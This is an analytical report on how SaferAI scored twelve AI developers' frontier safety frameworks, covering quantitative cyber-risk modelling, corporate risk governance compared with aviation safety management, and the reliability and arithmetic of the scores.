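| Threat scenario | The model steals vital data or holds the company to ransom, quickly or for much less than criminals usually charge | How often anyone would try, and the chance of success at each step |
| Capability | The model reliably solves complex hacking challenges at a professional level | A test score |
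| Risk level | "Critical" if the model uniquely enables the attack, "high" if it helps significantly, and otherwise "moderate" | A fixed rule for getting from test results to a level |
| Safeguards | Filters against misuse, further training and staged release, to reduce the risk to a moderate level | How well the safeguards have to work |
| Residual risk | A review by several teams, then a decision by company leaders | A limit to compare the risk with |

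An outsider can follow Meta's reasoning from the outcome to the capability fairly easily. The risk level is harder to follow because Meta decides it by expert deliberation, and an outsider can't check whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a model reaches the high level and Meta adds a filter that stops 90% of attempted attacks. The risk is now a tenth of what it was, but it could still be too high if criminals make thousands of attempts. Meta's framework gives neither the number of attempts nor the harm a successful one would do, so nobody can work out from it whether the remaining risk is moderate.

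If the model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent a catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model. This is partly reasonable, since breaking into a network doesn't always lead to a disaster. But a model can also cross the published threshold and later return to a lower level because Meta has changed the scenarios.

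Meta says it cannot define a fixed set of quantitative measures with current tests. If so, the gap is partly due to the state of the science rather than Meta's choices.

### Do the methods exist?

Stelling and colleagues think developers across the industry may also score badly on risk analysis and evaluation because the methods they need do not exist yet. The best existing provisions together score only 22 percentage points above the median in this area, compared with 55 points in governance.

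In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten existing techniques for finding and analysing hazards, all from other safety-critical industries, and suggested how AI developers could use them. In the fishbone method, a team starts from a bad outcome and sorts its possible causes into groups. A bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers marked in between. Koessler and Schuett thought that developers should at least use these techniques, though they did not expect them to be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. Meta could have published a bow-tie diagram of its cyberattack scenario without estimating any probabilities.

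Putting numbers on such a diagram is harder. The most detailed attempt so far is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which a team led by SaferAI's Malcolm Murray modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the team estimated the expected damage per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

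An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the team multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the previous one succeeding. As a hypothetical example, if an attack has six steps and criminals complete each one 80% of the time, about 26% of attacks succeed. If a model raises the success rate of one step to 95%, about 31% of attacks succeed.

This is a simplified version of the trees that nuclear engineers use. The team used at most 14 broad steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They considered mapping every route into a typical network but decided against it because no single network represents all the possible targets, there is little data on particular networks, and experts would have had to estimate far too many probabilities.

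Cybersecurity specialists had trouble with such numbers before AI. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, their techniques for building scenarios are well developed, but they have too little data and their field changes too quickly. Their widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a software flaw but largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it in a given setting. Developers' capability thresholds have much the same limitation.

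### How reliable the numbers are

No data link a model's test scores to real attacks, so Murray's team relied on expert judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for just one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

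For the small-company attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities like the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. That difference could easily change whether a model is within a developer's risk tolerance.

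For ransomware against a large company, the attack most like Meta's scenario, the risk model produced a lower risk with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The team's explanations are that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder the attackers, and that they often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. Taken literally, the result would mean that a developer's AI protects large companies from ransomware. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, but thinks the results can help set priorities.

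SaferAI's model also leaves out safeguards. The modelers assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for safeguards in future, which would play the same role as *b*, the share of attempts that get past safeguards, in the earlier example of a pair of thresholds. Without that factor, even SaferAI's own model can't show that a pair of thresholds keeps residual risk below a tolerance, which SaferAI's assessors ask developers to show.

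*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes other researchers' work on different parts of the problem. Barrett and colleagues did include safeguards, in a safety case that combines evidence on threats with evidence on how well the safeguards work. But the uncertainties in this approach compound. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, there is only about a 60% chance that all of them are true.

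Luca Righetti and John Halstead estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would be if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Their method turns a possible test result into a change in risk, a step needed to set a capability threshold.

Wisakanto and colleagues sorted probabilities into broad bands rather than giving precise figures. This may be a good compromise for now. A developer might be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, but it could still find it useful to know whether the risk is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

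Most of this work is about people misusing a model. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control too, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Murray's team acknowledges that its approach can't handle entirely new kinds of attack, so better risk models would not replace the search for unknown risks.

### What developers could do without new methods

Missing methods explain only part of the low scores in risk analysis and evaluation. Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of that dimension, and turning it into thresholds makes up 65%. The best existing provisions score 23% and 48% on these two areas, which produces the peer ceiling:

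0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48 ≈ 39%

A company can choose a tolerance before it knows how to measure its models against it. If a developer got full marks for its tolerance and matched the best existing thresholds, it would score

0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 48 ≈ 66%

Even if a developer stated its risk tolerance only in words, the total would rise to about 48%, provided it also consulted the public or regulators and justified any departure from other industries' norms. At first, nobody could reliably check whether a model stayed within the limit, but outsiders could ask the developer why it chose that limit and what evidence it had for each release.

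Closing several of the other gaps also depends more on developers' decisions than on new research. A developer could promise now not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, or copy Anthropic's testing schedule. Loss of control is different because it requires an assurance process that works, which a company can't create just by deciding to. But a company could publish a date by which it expects to need that process and commit to pausing if the process isn't ready.

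## Which organisational and oversight elements are missing

Few of the frameworks provide for a risk officer or auditors, although developers could appoint them without any new science. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on risk governance, which covers how a company organises and oversees its safety decisions. Scores ranged from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic), with a median of 20%. METR's checklist marks all twelve developers as having accountability arrangements, so the low scores mostly reflect how limited those arrangements are.

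### The three-lines model

SaferAI's governance criteria largely follow the three-lines model, which banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who take risks in their work, such as the team that builds a model and the executives who release it. They are responsible for managing those risks. The second line is a separate risk function that advises them and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than management.

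Suppose that a week before a planned release, tests suggest a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The head of the product, who is responsible for the consequences, wants to release it with a filter. The risk officer thinks the testers didn't try hard enough to bypass the filter and raises this with the chief executive. Months later, the auditors check whether the tests took place, what the chief executive did about the objection, and whether the filter works.

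The table groups the main criteria by their place in this model. The medians come from SaferAI's published marks for the twelve frameworks.

| Place in the model | What SaferAI looked for | Median | Developers at 10% or less | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Named owners for each risk | 10% | 7 | Microsoft, 75% |
| First line | A risk committee of managers | 0% | 10 | G42, 90% |
| First line | Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 63% | 2 | Six developers, 75% |
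| First line | Escalation procedures for incidents | 25% | 5 | NVIDIA, 75% |
| Second line | An executive risk officer | 0% | 8 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Second line | A committee that advises management on risk | 5% | 8 | OpenAI, 90% |
| Second line | People who can challenge management | 10% | 7 | OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA, 50% |
| Second line | A central risk function | 0% | 10 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Second line | Risk reports to senior management and the board | 25% | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, 75% |
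| Third line | Internal audit | 0% | 9 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Outside the company | External audit | 10% | 7 | G42, 90% |
| Board | A board committee that oversees risk | 0% | 9 | OpenAI, Naver, 90% |
| Beyond the board | Another oversight body | 0% | 11 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Culture | Training, drills and similar habits | 10% | 8 | NVIDIA, 75% |
| Culture | Protected channels for reporting problems | 5% | 7 | Anthropic, G42, 90% |

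Scores tend to be lower for functions further from the people who make the decisions. The median score is 29% for decision-making as a whole, 14% for advice and challenge, 11% for audit, and 3% for oversight by the board and similar bodies.

In *Transforming Risk Governance at Frontier AI Companies* (2024), Ben Robinson and James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already found that companies' risk management was ad hoc and fragmented, with no overall structure. They recommended the three-lines model. Their proposals included a central risk team under a chief risk officer, internal and external audits, and protected channels for staff to raise concerns. Most of the twelve frameworks came out after their report, but the median score on each of these elements is 10% or less.

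### How companies decide

Go/no-go protocols, which describe how a developer decides whether to develop or release a model, are the strongest element of decision-making. Ten developers scored 50% or more on them. Six of the ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, scored 75% because they explain who decides and on what basis.

A clear protocol can still leave the decision entirely to executives. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and scored 75% on this criterion. It measures whether outsiders can tell how the company decides, so a developer doesn't lose marks on it if nobody can overrule its chief executive.

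The frameworks are vaguer about who is responsible for a risk between these decisions. Microsoft did best here because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. Without a named owner, responsibility for a cybersecurity risk might be split among the research, security and product teams, and each could reasonably assume that another was monitoring it.

G42 is the only developer with a formal risk committee at management level. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Nine developers scored 0% on this criterion. Some of them have managers who meet to discuss releases, but no body set up specifically for risk.

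### A risk officer who also decides

Anthropic was the only developer to score more than 25% for an executive risk officer. SaferAI's checklist requires this executive to make sure that the risk management process works, without owning the risks. In the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw how the company carried out the policy, which is second-line work, but also approved training and deployment decisions, which is first-line work. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which line the role belonged to.

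People find it hard to challenge a decision they helped to make. If the officer and the chief executive both thought a model was safe enough, Anthropic's policy gave nobody else the permanent job of arguing against them. The company scored 25% for challenge because it asked for feedback from staff and outsiders but largely decided for itself when to do so.

Anthropic's staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the same officer who approved releases. The company partly addressed this conflict by promising a way to report the officer's own conduct to board members. A report about another team's breach would still go to the officer, even if it concerned a release the officer had approved.

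Aviation separates these roles more clearly. In ICAO's guidance, a safety manager answers to the accountable executive for how well the safety management system performs and provides safety services to other departments. Department managers remain responsible for the risks in their own operations.

OpenAI has a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, where Anthropic had an officer. The group reviews test results and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI scored 90% for advice because of this group, but only 50% for challenge, because the leaders can make decisions without the group's participation. G42 also scored 50% for challenge, on the grounds that its governance board plausibly advises and challenges management. But the same board earned G42 its 90% for a decision-making committee, so it has much the same problem as Anthropic's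 officer.

No developer clearly has a central risk function to coordinate all this work. NVIDIA comes closest, with teams that have the authority and expertise to intervene, but it doesn't specify their roles.

### Audit and the board

Seven developers scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored 50% because its framework is subject to the company's ordinary governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It's unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks and safeguards, or only whether staff followed the procedures.

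Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can establish that Anthropic wrote a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the right people before release, but wouldn't assess whether the tests behind the report were any good.

The assessors weren't entirely consistent in how they scored compliance audits. They gave G42 only 25% for its internal audits, explaining that verifying compliance differs from checking whether safeguards are effective, but 90% for its external audits, which also verify compliance. Part of the reason is that G42 also seeks outside experts' advice on its capability and safeguards assessments. The checklist for external auditors also explicitly counts compliance reviews, while the one for internal audit requires reviews of risks and safeguards.

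Auditors need someone to report to, but only OpenAI and Naver scored more than 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This gives the board more power than a right to be informed would, but the board can't independently check a decision it makes itself.

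Anthropic's board approved the company's policy and received its safety reports, but Anthropic scored only 25% because it described no board committee dedicated to risk. It scored 75% for oversight from outside the board, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust also received the reports, and Anthropic consulted it on policy changes. No other developer scored more than 10% on this measure.

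### Culture and reporting channels

Oversight committees depend on people telling them about problems. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for their reporting channels. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, committed to a policy that protects staff from retaliation for reporting breaches, and promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI scored 75% for protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation, and six developers scored 0%.

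NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture. It interviews its engineers about early signs of risk and commits to regular safety drills. OpenAI's first framework also provided for drills, but a later version dropped them.

SaferAI also looked for a strong "tone from the top", or language showing the company's commitment to managing risk. This is the easiest governance criterion to meet with words alone. xAI got 50%, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". It scored 58% for culture overall, second to Anthropic's 63%, even though its 5% for risk treatment was the lowest.

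### Known practices that few developers have adopted

Risk governance has the highest peer ceiling of the four dimensions, at 75%, and the largest gap between the ceiling and the median, at 55 percentage points. The ceiling is high because, on 16 of the 20 governance criteria, at least one developer scored 75% or more, compared with 3 of the 15 criteria in risk analysis and evaluation. The median is low because developers rarely do well on the same criteria. For example, Microsoft has risk owners but scored 0% for a management committee, while G42 has the committee but scored 0% for risk owners.

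Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers need to adopt existing governance practices, whereas risk analysis may need new methods. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, which a developer can copy, but methods for showing that safeguards keep risk below a limit are still immature. In the terms Ziosi and colleagues use in their 2026 follow-up, most of the governance gaps would be failures of implementation rather than signs of missing scientific consensus.

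Google DeepMind's score shows how much a developer could gain by copying. It got 12% for governance. Suppose it adopted five provisions from other developers' frameworks and changed nothing else:

| Provision | Google DeepMind's mark | Mark after copying | Gain in governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | 0% | 90% | 9.0 points |
| G42's external audit | 10% | 90% | 8.0 points |
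| G42's management committee | 0% | 90% | 5.6 points |
| Microsoft's internal audit | 10% | 50% | 4.0 points |
| Anthropic's risk officer | 0% | 75% | 2.5 points |

Its governance score would rise to about 41%, second only to Anthropic's. Its overall score would rise from 20% to about 27%.

But the 55-point gap probably overstates how much any one company is failing to adopt. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, is 29 points above the median. The other 26 points separate Anthropic from a hypothetical company that combines the best version of each body. Some of these bodies can partly replace one another, so a company with a strong advisory group may have less need of a powerful risk officer. Most companies also have nothing like Anthropic's trust above their boards. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which has the best management committee and external audit. Without G42, the ceiling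 would be about 70% and the median 18%, so a large gap would remain.

Internal audit may also be harder to copy from other industries than a committee. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how these companies should organise internal assurance. A bank's auditors can check a loan against written rules, but an AI developer's auditors would need to judge whether testers had elicited all of a model's capabilities. This may help explain why no developer scored more than 50% on the criterion.

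Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have the most experience of corporate governance, but none of their frameworks scored more than 25% for governance. All four are listed in the United States, where the rules require an audit committee on the board. Stelling and colleagues offer three possible explanations: frontier AI needs different practices, the companies haven't applied their experience or described it in their frameworks, or they face different pressures to publish details.

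The second explanation clearly applies to Google DeepMind. Version 2 of its framework named three councils that reviewed safety decisions, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and the company's score for an advisory committee fell, though the councils may well be working as before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* advises that companies' frameworks may list internal compliance commitments where feasible and where other governance documents don't cover them. A developer that followed this advice could score 0% for audit rules it keeps in another document.

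The published texts certainly lack these elements, but the companies themselves could be missing fewer of them. Regulation may narrow both gaps. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice includes a commitment on allocating responsibility for assurance. Aviation also moved from guidance to obligation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* dates ICAO's first safety management manual to 2006 and the worldwide requirement for safety management systems to 2013.

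### SaferAI's criteria and the elements of an SMS

Comparing SaferAI's criteria with aviation's safety management system is one way to check what the criteria leave out. No published source appears to map AI safety criteria onto the twelve elements that ICAO's *Annex 19* requires, so the pairings below are this report's own interpretation, and another reader might match some of them differently. The scores are medians.

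| SMS element | Nearest SaferAI criteria | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Tone from the top | 25% |
| Safety accountability and responsibilities | Risk owners; go/no-go protocols | 10%; 63% |
| Appointment of key safety personnel | Executive risk officer; central risk function | 0%; 0% |
| Coordination of emergency response planning | Escalation procedures for incidents | 25% |
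| SMS documentation | None of its own | Not scored |
| Hazard identification | Coverage of known risks; internal search for unknown risks | 25%; 0% |
| Safety risk assessment and mitigation | Risk analysis and evaluation; safeguards | 17%; 21% |
| Safety performance monitoring and measurement | Monitoring of safeguards; internal audit | 12%; 0% |
| Management of change | None for the organisation; frequency of model tests covers a small part | Not scored |
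| Continuous improvement of the SMS | None of its own; updates count as one sign of risk culture | Not scored |
| Training and education | None of its own; training counts as one sign of risk culture | Not scored |
| Safety communication | Protected reporting channels, loosely | 5% |

A low score in this table means most frameworks lack something SaferAI looked for. "Not scored" means only that SaferAI has no separate criterion for the element, so developers may or may not have it.

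### Managing change

In aviation, managing change means working out how a change could affect safety before making it. Copenhagen Airport, one of ICAO's examples, puts every change through a risk assessment. For an AI developer, the obvious change is a new model. SaferAI's criteria cover this fairly well, including how often developers test and how they account for later improvements, such as better tools.

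Other changes can matter just as much, such as moving half of the safety team to product work, handing monitoring to a supplier or giving a model access to the company's internal systems. None of the 65 criteria directly addresses whether a developer would assess the risk of such changes, so a developer with an excellent process for doing this would get little or no credit for it.

A developer can also change the framework itself. One week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic reduced the range of insiders that its security standard required protection against. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic didn't justify the change. A proper change-management process would have required the company to assess how much the narrower standard increased the risk of theft and to record who accepted the increase.

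xAI also weakened its commitments between February and August 2025. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the later text reads "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's marks for the weaker content and recommended that developers publish change logs with reasons. However, they have no criterion for a change log. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy, but under the present criteria this explanation would earn it nothing by itself.

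The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies describe how they will update their frameworks, including any events that trigger an update and any special approvals an update needs. METR found an updating policy in all twelve frameworks. The frameworks therefore cover this part of managing change, at least in outline, but SaferAI's scoring mostly leaves it out.

### Improvement, training and communication

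SaferAI has no separate criterion for continuous improvement. It mentions "continuous updates of the framework" only as one example of a strong risk culture, and credits similar promises under other headings. Microsoft's reviews every six months helped it score 90% for describing its governance publicly, and Meta's promise to update its framework after observing models in use counted towards its 50% for monitoring safeguards. Because the credit is scattered, readers can't tell from the scores how many developers have a way to learn from their mistakes.

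Most frameworks omit safety training, and SaferAI has no separate criterion for it. SaferAI lists it with drills and updates as signs of a strong risk culture, so a developer can score well without it. Anthropic got 50% for risk culture because it required periodic training in information security. That training could help prevent theft of a model's weights, but it wouldn't teach a manager how to interpret the results of a biology test before approving a release. Airlines, by contrast, have to train people for their particular duties in the safety system.

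Safety communication in aviation runs mainly from the organisation to its staff, who need to know how the safety system works, what hazards have come up and why a procedure has changed. SaferAI's nearest criterion is for reporting channels, which carry information from staff to the organisation. The frameworks contain a little of what aviation requires. For example, Anthropic shared summaries of its model evaluations with staff, and OpenAI's employees can ask for summaries of test results. SaferAI counts this as transparency about evaluations, along with what the companies tell governments and the public.

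### Emergency plans and records

SaferAI's criterion for escalation procedures covers what a company will do in an incident, including how it will limit harm and share information. NVIDIA got 75%, partly because it tests its emergency plans with drills. xAI got 50% for describing its responses in some detail, but it kept discretion over every step. Five developers scored 10% or less.

ICAO's element is about coordinating emergency plans with those of other organisations, and applies only to providers that must have such a plan. For example, an airport's plan has to fit with those of the fire service and nearby hospitals. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer might need help from its cloud provider, other developers and the government within hours. The developer could get a good mark from SaferAI for its internal response without having arranged any of this help in advance.

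Documentation is a special case because every SaferAI score depends on it. A framework is in some ways a public version of an SMS manual, which, according to ICAO, sets out an organisation's safety policies, processes and procedures for its staff. But the frameworks average only about eight pages, which is very short for a manual that employees could work from.

An SMS also produces records, such as lists of hazards and decisions about them. NVIDIA maintains a repository of potential hazards, and OpenAI writes reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards for its advisory group. SaferAI gives credit for both under risk tracking and reporting, but has no criterion for how long a developer keeps such records or whether the developer's auditors can see them. Without the records, an auditor who arrived a year after a release would have to rely on people's memories of why they approved it.

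## How stable the scores are

Four SaferAI researchers graded the frameworks, and SaferAI chose the weights that turn the grades into percentages. Other graders or weights might have produced different results, and some of SaferAI's earlier scores differ from its current ones. Some findings stay the same under all of these changes, but Anthropic's first place can depend on a single criterion.

### Would other graders give the same marks?

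Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent graders give the same score to the same text. The simplest measure is how often two graders give exactly the same mark, but they will sometimes match by luck, especially if most marks are low. Of the 780 marks in the full table by Stelling and colleagues, 330 are 0% and another 156 are 10%. If two graders handed out marks at random in the same proportions, they would match about 27% of the time:

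0.42² + 0.20² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.06² + 0.02² ≈ 0.27

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. If two graders actually matched on 70% of the marks, kappa would be

(0.70 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close, which suits SaferAI's seven-step scale because two graders who give 25% and 50% disagree much less than two who give 0% and 90%.

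Stelling and colleagues don't report kappa or any similar statistic, and their procedure wasn't designed to produce one. The two reviewers checked marks that a colleague had already given, and the team continued until disagreements were minimal. This probably caught mistakes, but a reviewer who has just read a mark and the argument for it may accept one they wouldn't have given themselves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always clear and that reasonable graders might disagree, particularly about ambiguous passages.

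The AI Safety Index's outside reviewers give separate grades, so the Future of Life Institute could calculate how well they agree, but it keeps the individual grades confidential.

### What happened when SaferAI marked the same texts again

Some evidence comes from SaferAI's own changes of mind. xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks during the assessment, so the team rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' marks for consistency. The other ten frameworks didn't change. Even so, some of their marks differ between the full table, which appears to hold an earlier set, and the current results:

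| Developer | Criterion | Full table | Current results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Internal audit | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | Internal audit | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | External audit | 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Escalation procedures | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | Escalation procedures | 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Risk reports to senior management and the board | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | Protected reporting channels | 10% | 25% |
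| Meta | A process for finding new risks after release | 75% | 50% |

Each of these marks moved by one step on the scale. No company's overall score changed by more than about a point, and the companies' ranking stayed the same.

Scores on the separate dimensions were less stable. In the full table, Meta leads OpenAI on risk analysis and evaluation by 30% to 25%. In the current results, OpenAI leads by 28% to 27%, although neither company had changed its framework. Graders from outside SaferAI who hadn't seen the first marks would probably disagree more.

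### Random errors and harsh grading

A total is more reliable than a single mark if the errors are independent, because some are too high and others too low. Suppose each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the total is then 10 multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With SaferAI's weights this is

10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points

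It is about 2.1 points for the difference between two companies, so a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance, but the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 probably isn't. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon are within about three points of each other, so their order doesn't mean much.

Harsh grading doesn't average out in this way. If the graders had given every mark one step higher, so that 0% became 10%, 10% became 25% and so on, the average mark in the full table would rise from 19% to 35%, and Anthropic's overall score from 34% to about 55%. The ranking might hardly change, but the difference matters to anyone who reads the percentages as a measure of how far the industry has to go.

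The two first graders may also have differed in harshness, and one of them marked only governance. Governance has 20 of the 65 criteria but received 40 of the 62 marks of 75% or more in the full table. A more generous grader would have produced this pattern, but governance may also be easier to score well on, because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries and it's easier to write down who sits on a committee than to model a cyberattack.

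The reviewers checked that the standard was the same for every developer, but this doesn't show whether it was equally strict in every dimension. SaferAI could test this fairly easily by giving two outsiders the frameworks and checklists and having them redo a random sample of 100 of the 780 marks without seeing the original marks.

### Leaving out one dimension at a time

The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgements whatever method produced them. It recommends testing how much a ranking depends on its weights and other design choices. Stelling and colleagues don't report such a test.

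A simple test is to leave out one of the four dimensions and average the other three. The figures below come from SaferAI's current scores for the top six companies.

| Developer | All four | Without identification | Without analysis and evaluation | Without treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 37% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 34% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
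| G42 | 24% | 27% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 22% | 20% | 15% | 16% |

Leaving governance out of the scoring puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and drops G42 from third to fifth. Leaving out risk identification, where Microsoft scored only 7%, moves Microsoft up to fourth.

Anthropic and OpenAI stay in the top two throughout. No weighting of the four dimensions could put another company first, because OpenAI beats every company except Anthropic and G42 in all four, and Anthropic beats G42 in all four. New weights also couldn't bring any company to 50%, since none reached 50% in any dimension. Magic, Naver and Cohere stay in the bottom three whichever dimension is left out.

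### Anthropic's one-point lead

How much does governance have to count for Anthropic to lead? If *g* is its share of the total and the other three dimensions split the rest equally, the scores are

Anthropic: 49*g* + 29.3(1 − *g*)

OpenAI: 35*g* + 32.7(1 − *g*)

Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall scores are equal when the governance weight *g* is about 19%. SaferAI sets it at 25%, which puts Anthropic ahead by about one point, but OpenAI would lead at 15%. Neither weight is obviously wrong, and SaferAI gave governance no separate weight in its first ratings in 2024.

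Anthropic's lead also depends on a criterion that few companies could satisfy. SaferAI asks companies to have a body outside the board of directors oversee risk decisions. Anthropic scored 75% on this for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which adds 1.9 points to its overall score, while OpenAI scored 0%. If SaferAI dropped this criterion and based the whole oversight score on the board committee, where OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 25%, OpenAI would lead overall by about 35.5% to 33%.

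Other changes could also reverse the order. Anthropic's perfect mark for its testing schedule adds 1.25 points, and OpenAI got 0% there. Even lowering one mark by one step could be enough. Anthropic got 50% for covering the main known risks, and a mark of 25% would have lowered its score by 1.25 points. The two companies' overall scores are effectively tied, although their strengths differ.

### Sums that don't add up

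Not every subtotal in the full table follows from the marks and weights beside it. For assurance processes, OpenAI got 25%, 50% and 10% on three criteria with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%:

0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 32%

The table shows 30%. The subtotals for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon are also about two points too low. All twelve subtotals match if the first criterion counts for a third instead of 40%, so someone may have entered the wrong weight. This changes any overall score by less than 0.1 points.

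The subtotals for key risk indicators contain larger errors. Meta's subtotal is 33%, but its marks give 25%. Naver's is 15%, although none of the three marks it averages is above 10%. An error of this size changes an overall score by up to about half a point, which is too little to affect the broad results but nearly as large as Meta's current lead over Google DeepMind.

Readers can find such errors only because SaferAI published its marks and weights.

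### Meta's drop and OpenAI's rise

The sheet that the Future of Life Institute published with its Summer 2025 index almost certainly shows SaferAI's scores from July 2025. On that sheet, Meta scored 33% for risk identification and OpenAI scored 27%. In the later assessment, Meta scored 23% and OpenAI scored 32%. Meta fell from first to third among the five companies on the sheet.

The framework texts don't explain this. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. Most of the marks on Meta and OpenAI did change:

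| Criterion | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, later | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 0% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Publishes risk models | 90% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Defines its modelling method | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Feeds red-teaming results into its risk models | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Gives priority to severe and probable risks | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
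| Has third parties validate its risk models | 50% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| **Risk identification** | **33%** | **23%** | **27%** | **32%** |

Most of Meta's drop comes from its mark for publishing risk models, which fell from 90% to 50%. That mark makes up 16% of the dimension, so the fall lowered Meta's score by 6.4 points. Lower marks for its method and for third-party validation took off another 4.8.

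OpenAI's total score rose by five points. It gained 13 points from higher marks on known risks and lost about seven from lower marks on risk modelling. Both changes came from SaferAI reassessing the same text, so the higher total doesn't mean that OpenAI improved its framework.

SaferAI also cut its criteria for the search for unknown risks from five to two. This made almost no difference, because Meta scored 0% there both times and OpenAI only fell from 3% to 0%. The weights of the three areas stayed the same. The cause must be either stricter grading or stricter checklists under the same headings. The sheet doesn't include the July checklists, so it is unclear which.

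Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time so that others can track each company's progress. The July figures don't fit into such a series. A fair comparison of two versions of a framework would require the same graders to mark both with the same checklists.

### Three figures for the peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues have given the peer ceiling as 51%, 52% and 54%. The difference between 51% and 54% comes entirely from risk analysis and evaluation:

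(47 + 28 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 51%

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 ≈ 54%

The 28% is OpenAI's score in that dimension, the highest of any real company. The definition requires combining the best mark on each criterion, but someone seems to have used the best company's total instead. The full table, where the peer ceiling is 52%, has the same problem. Its figure for the dimension is 30%, which was Meta's score at the time. Combining the best marks gives 39% for the dimension, so a peer ceiling of 54% fits the definition.

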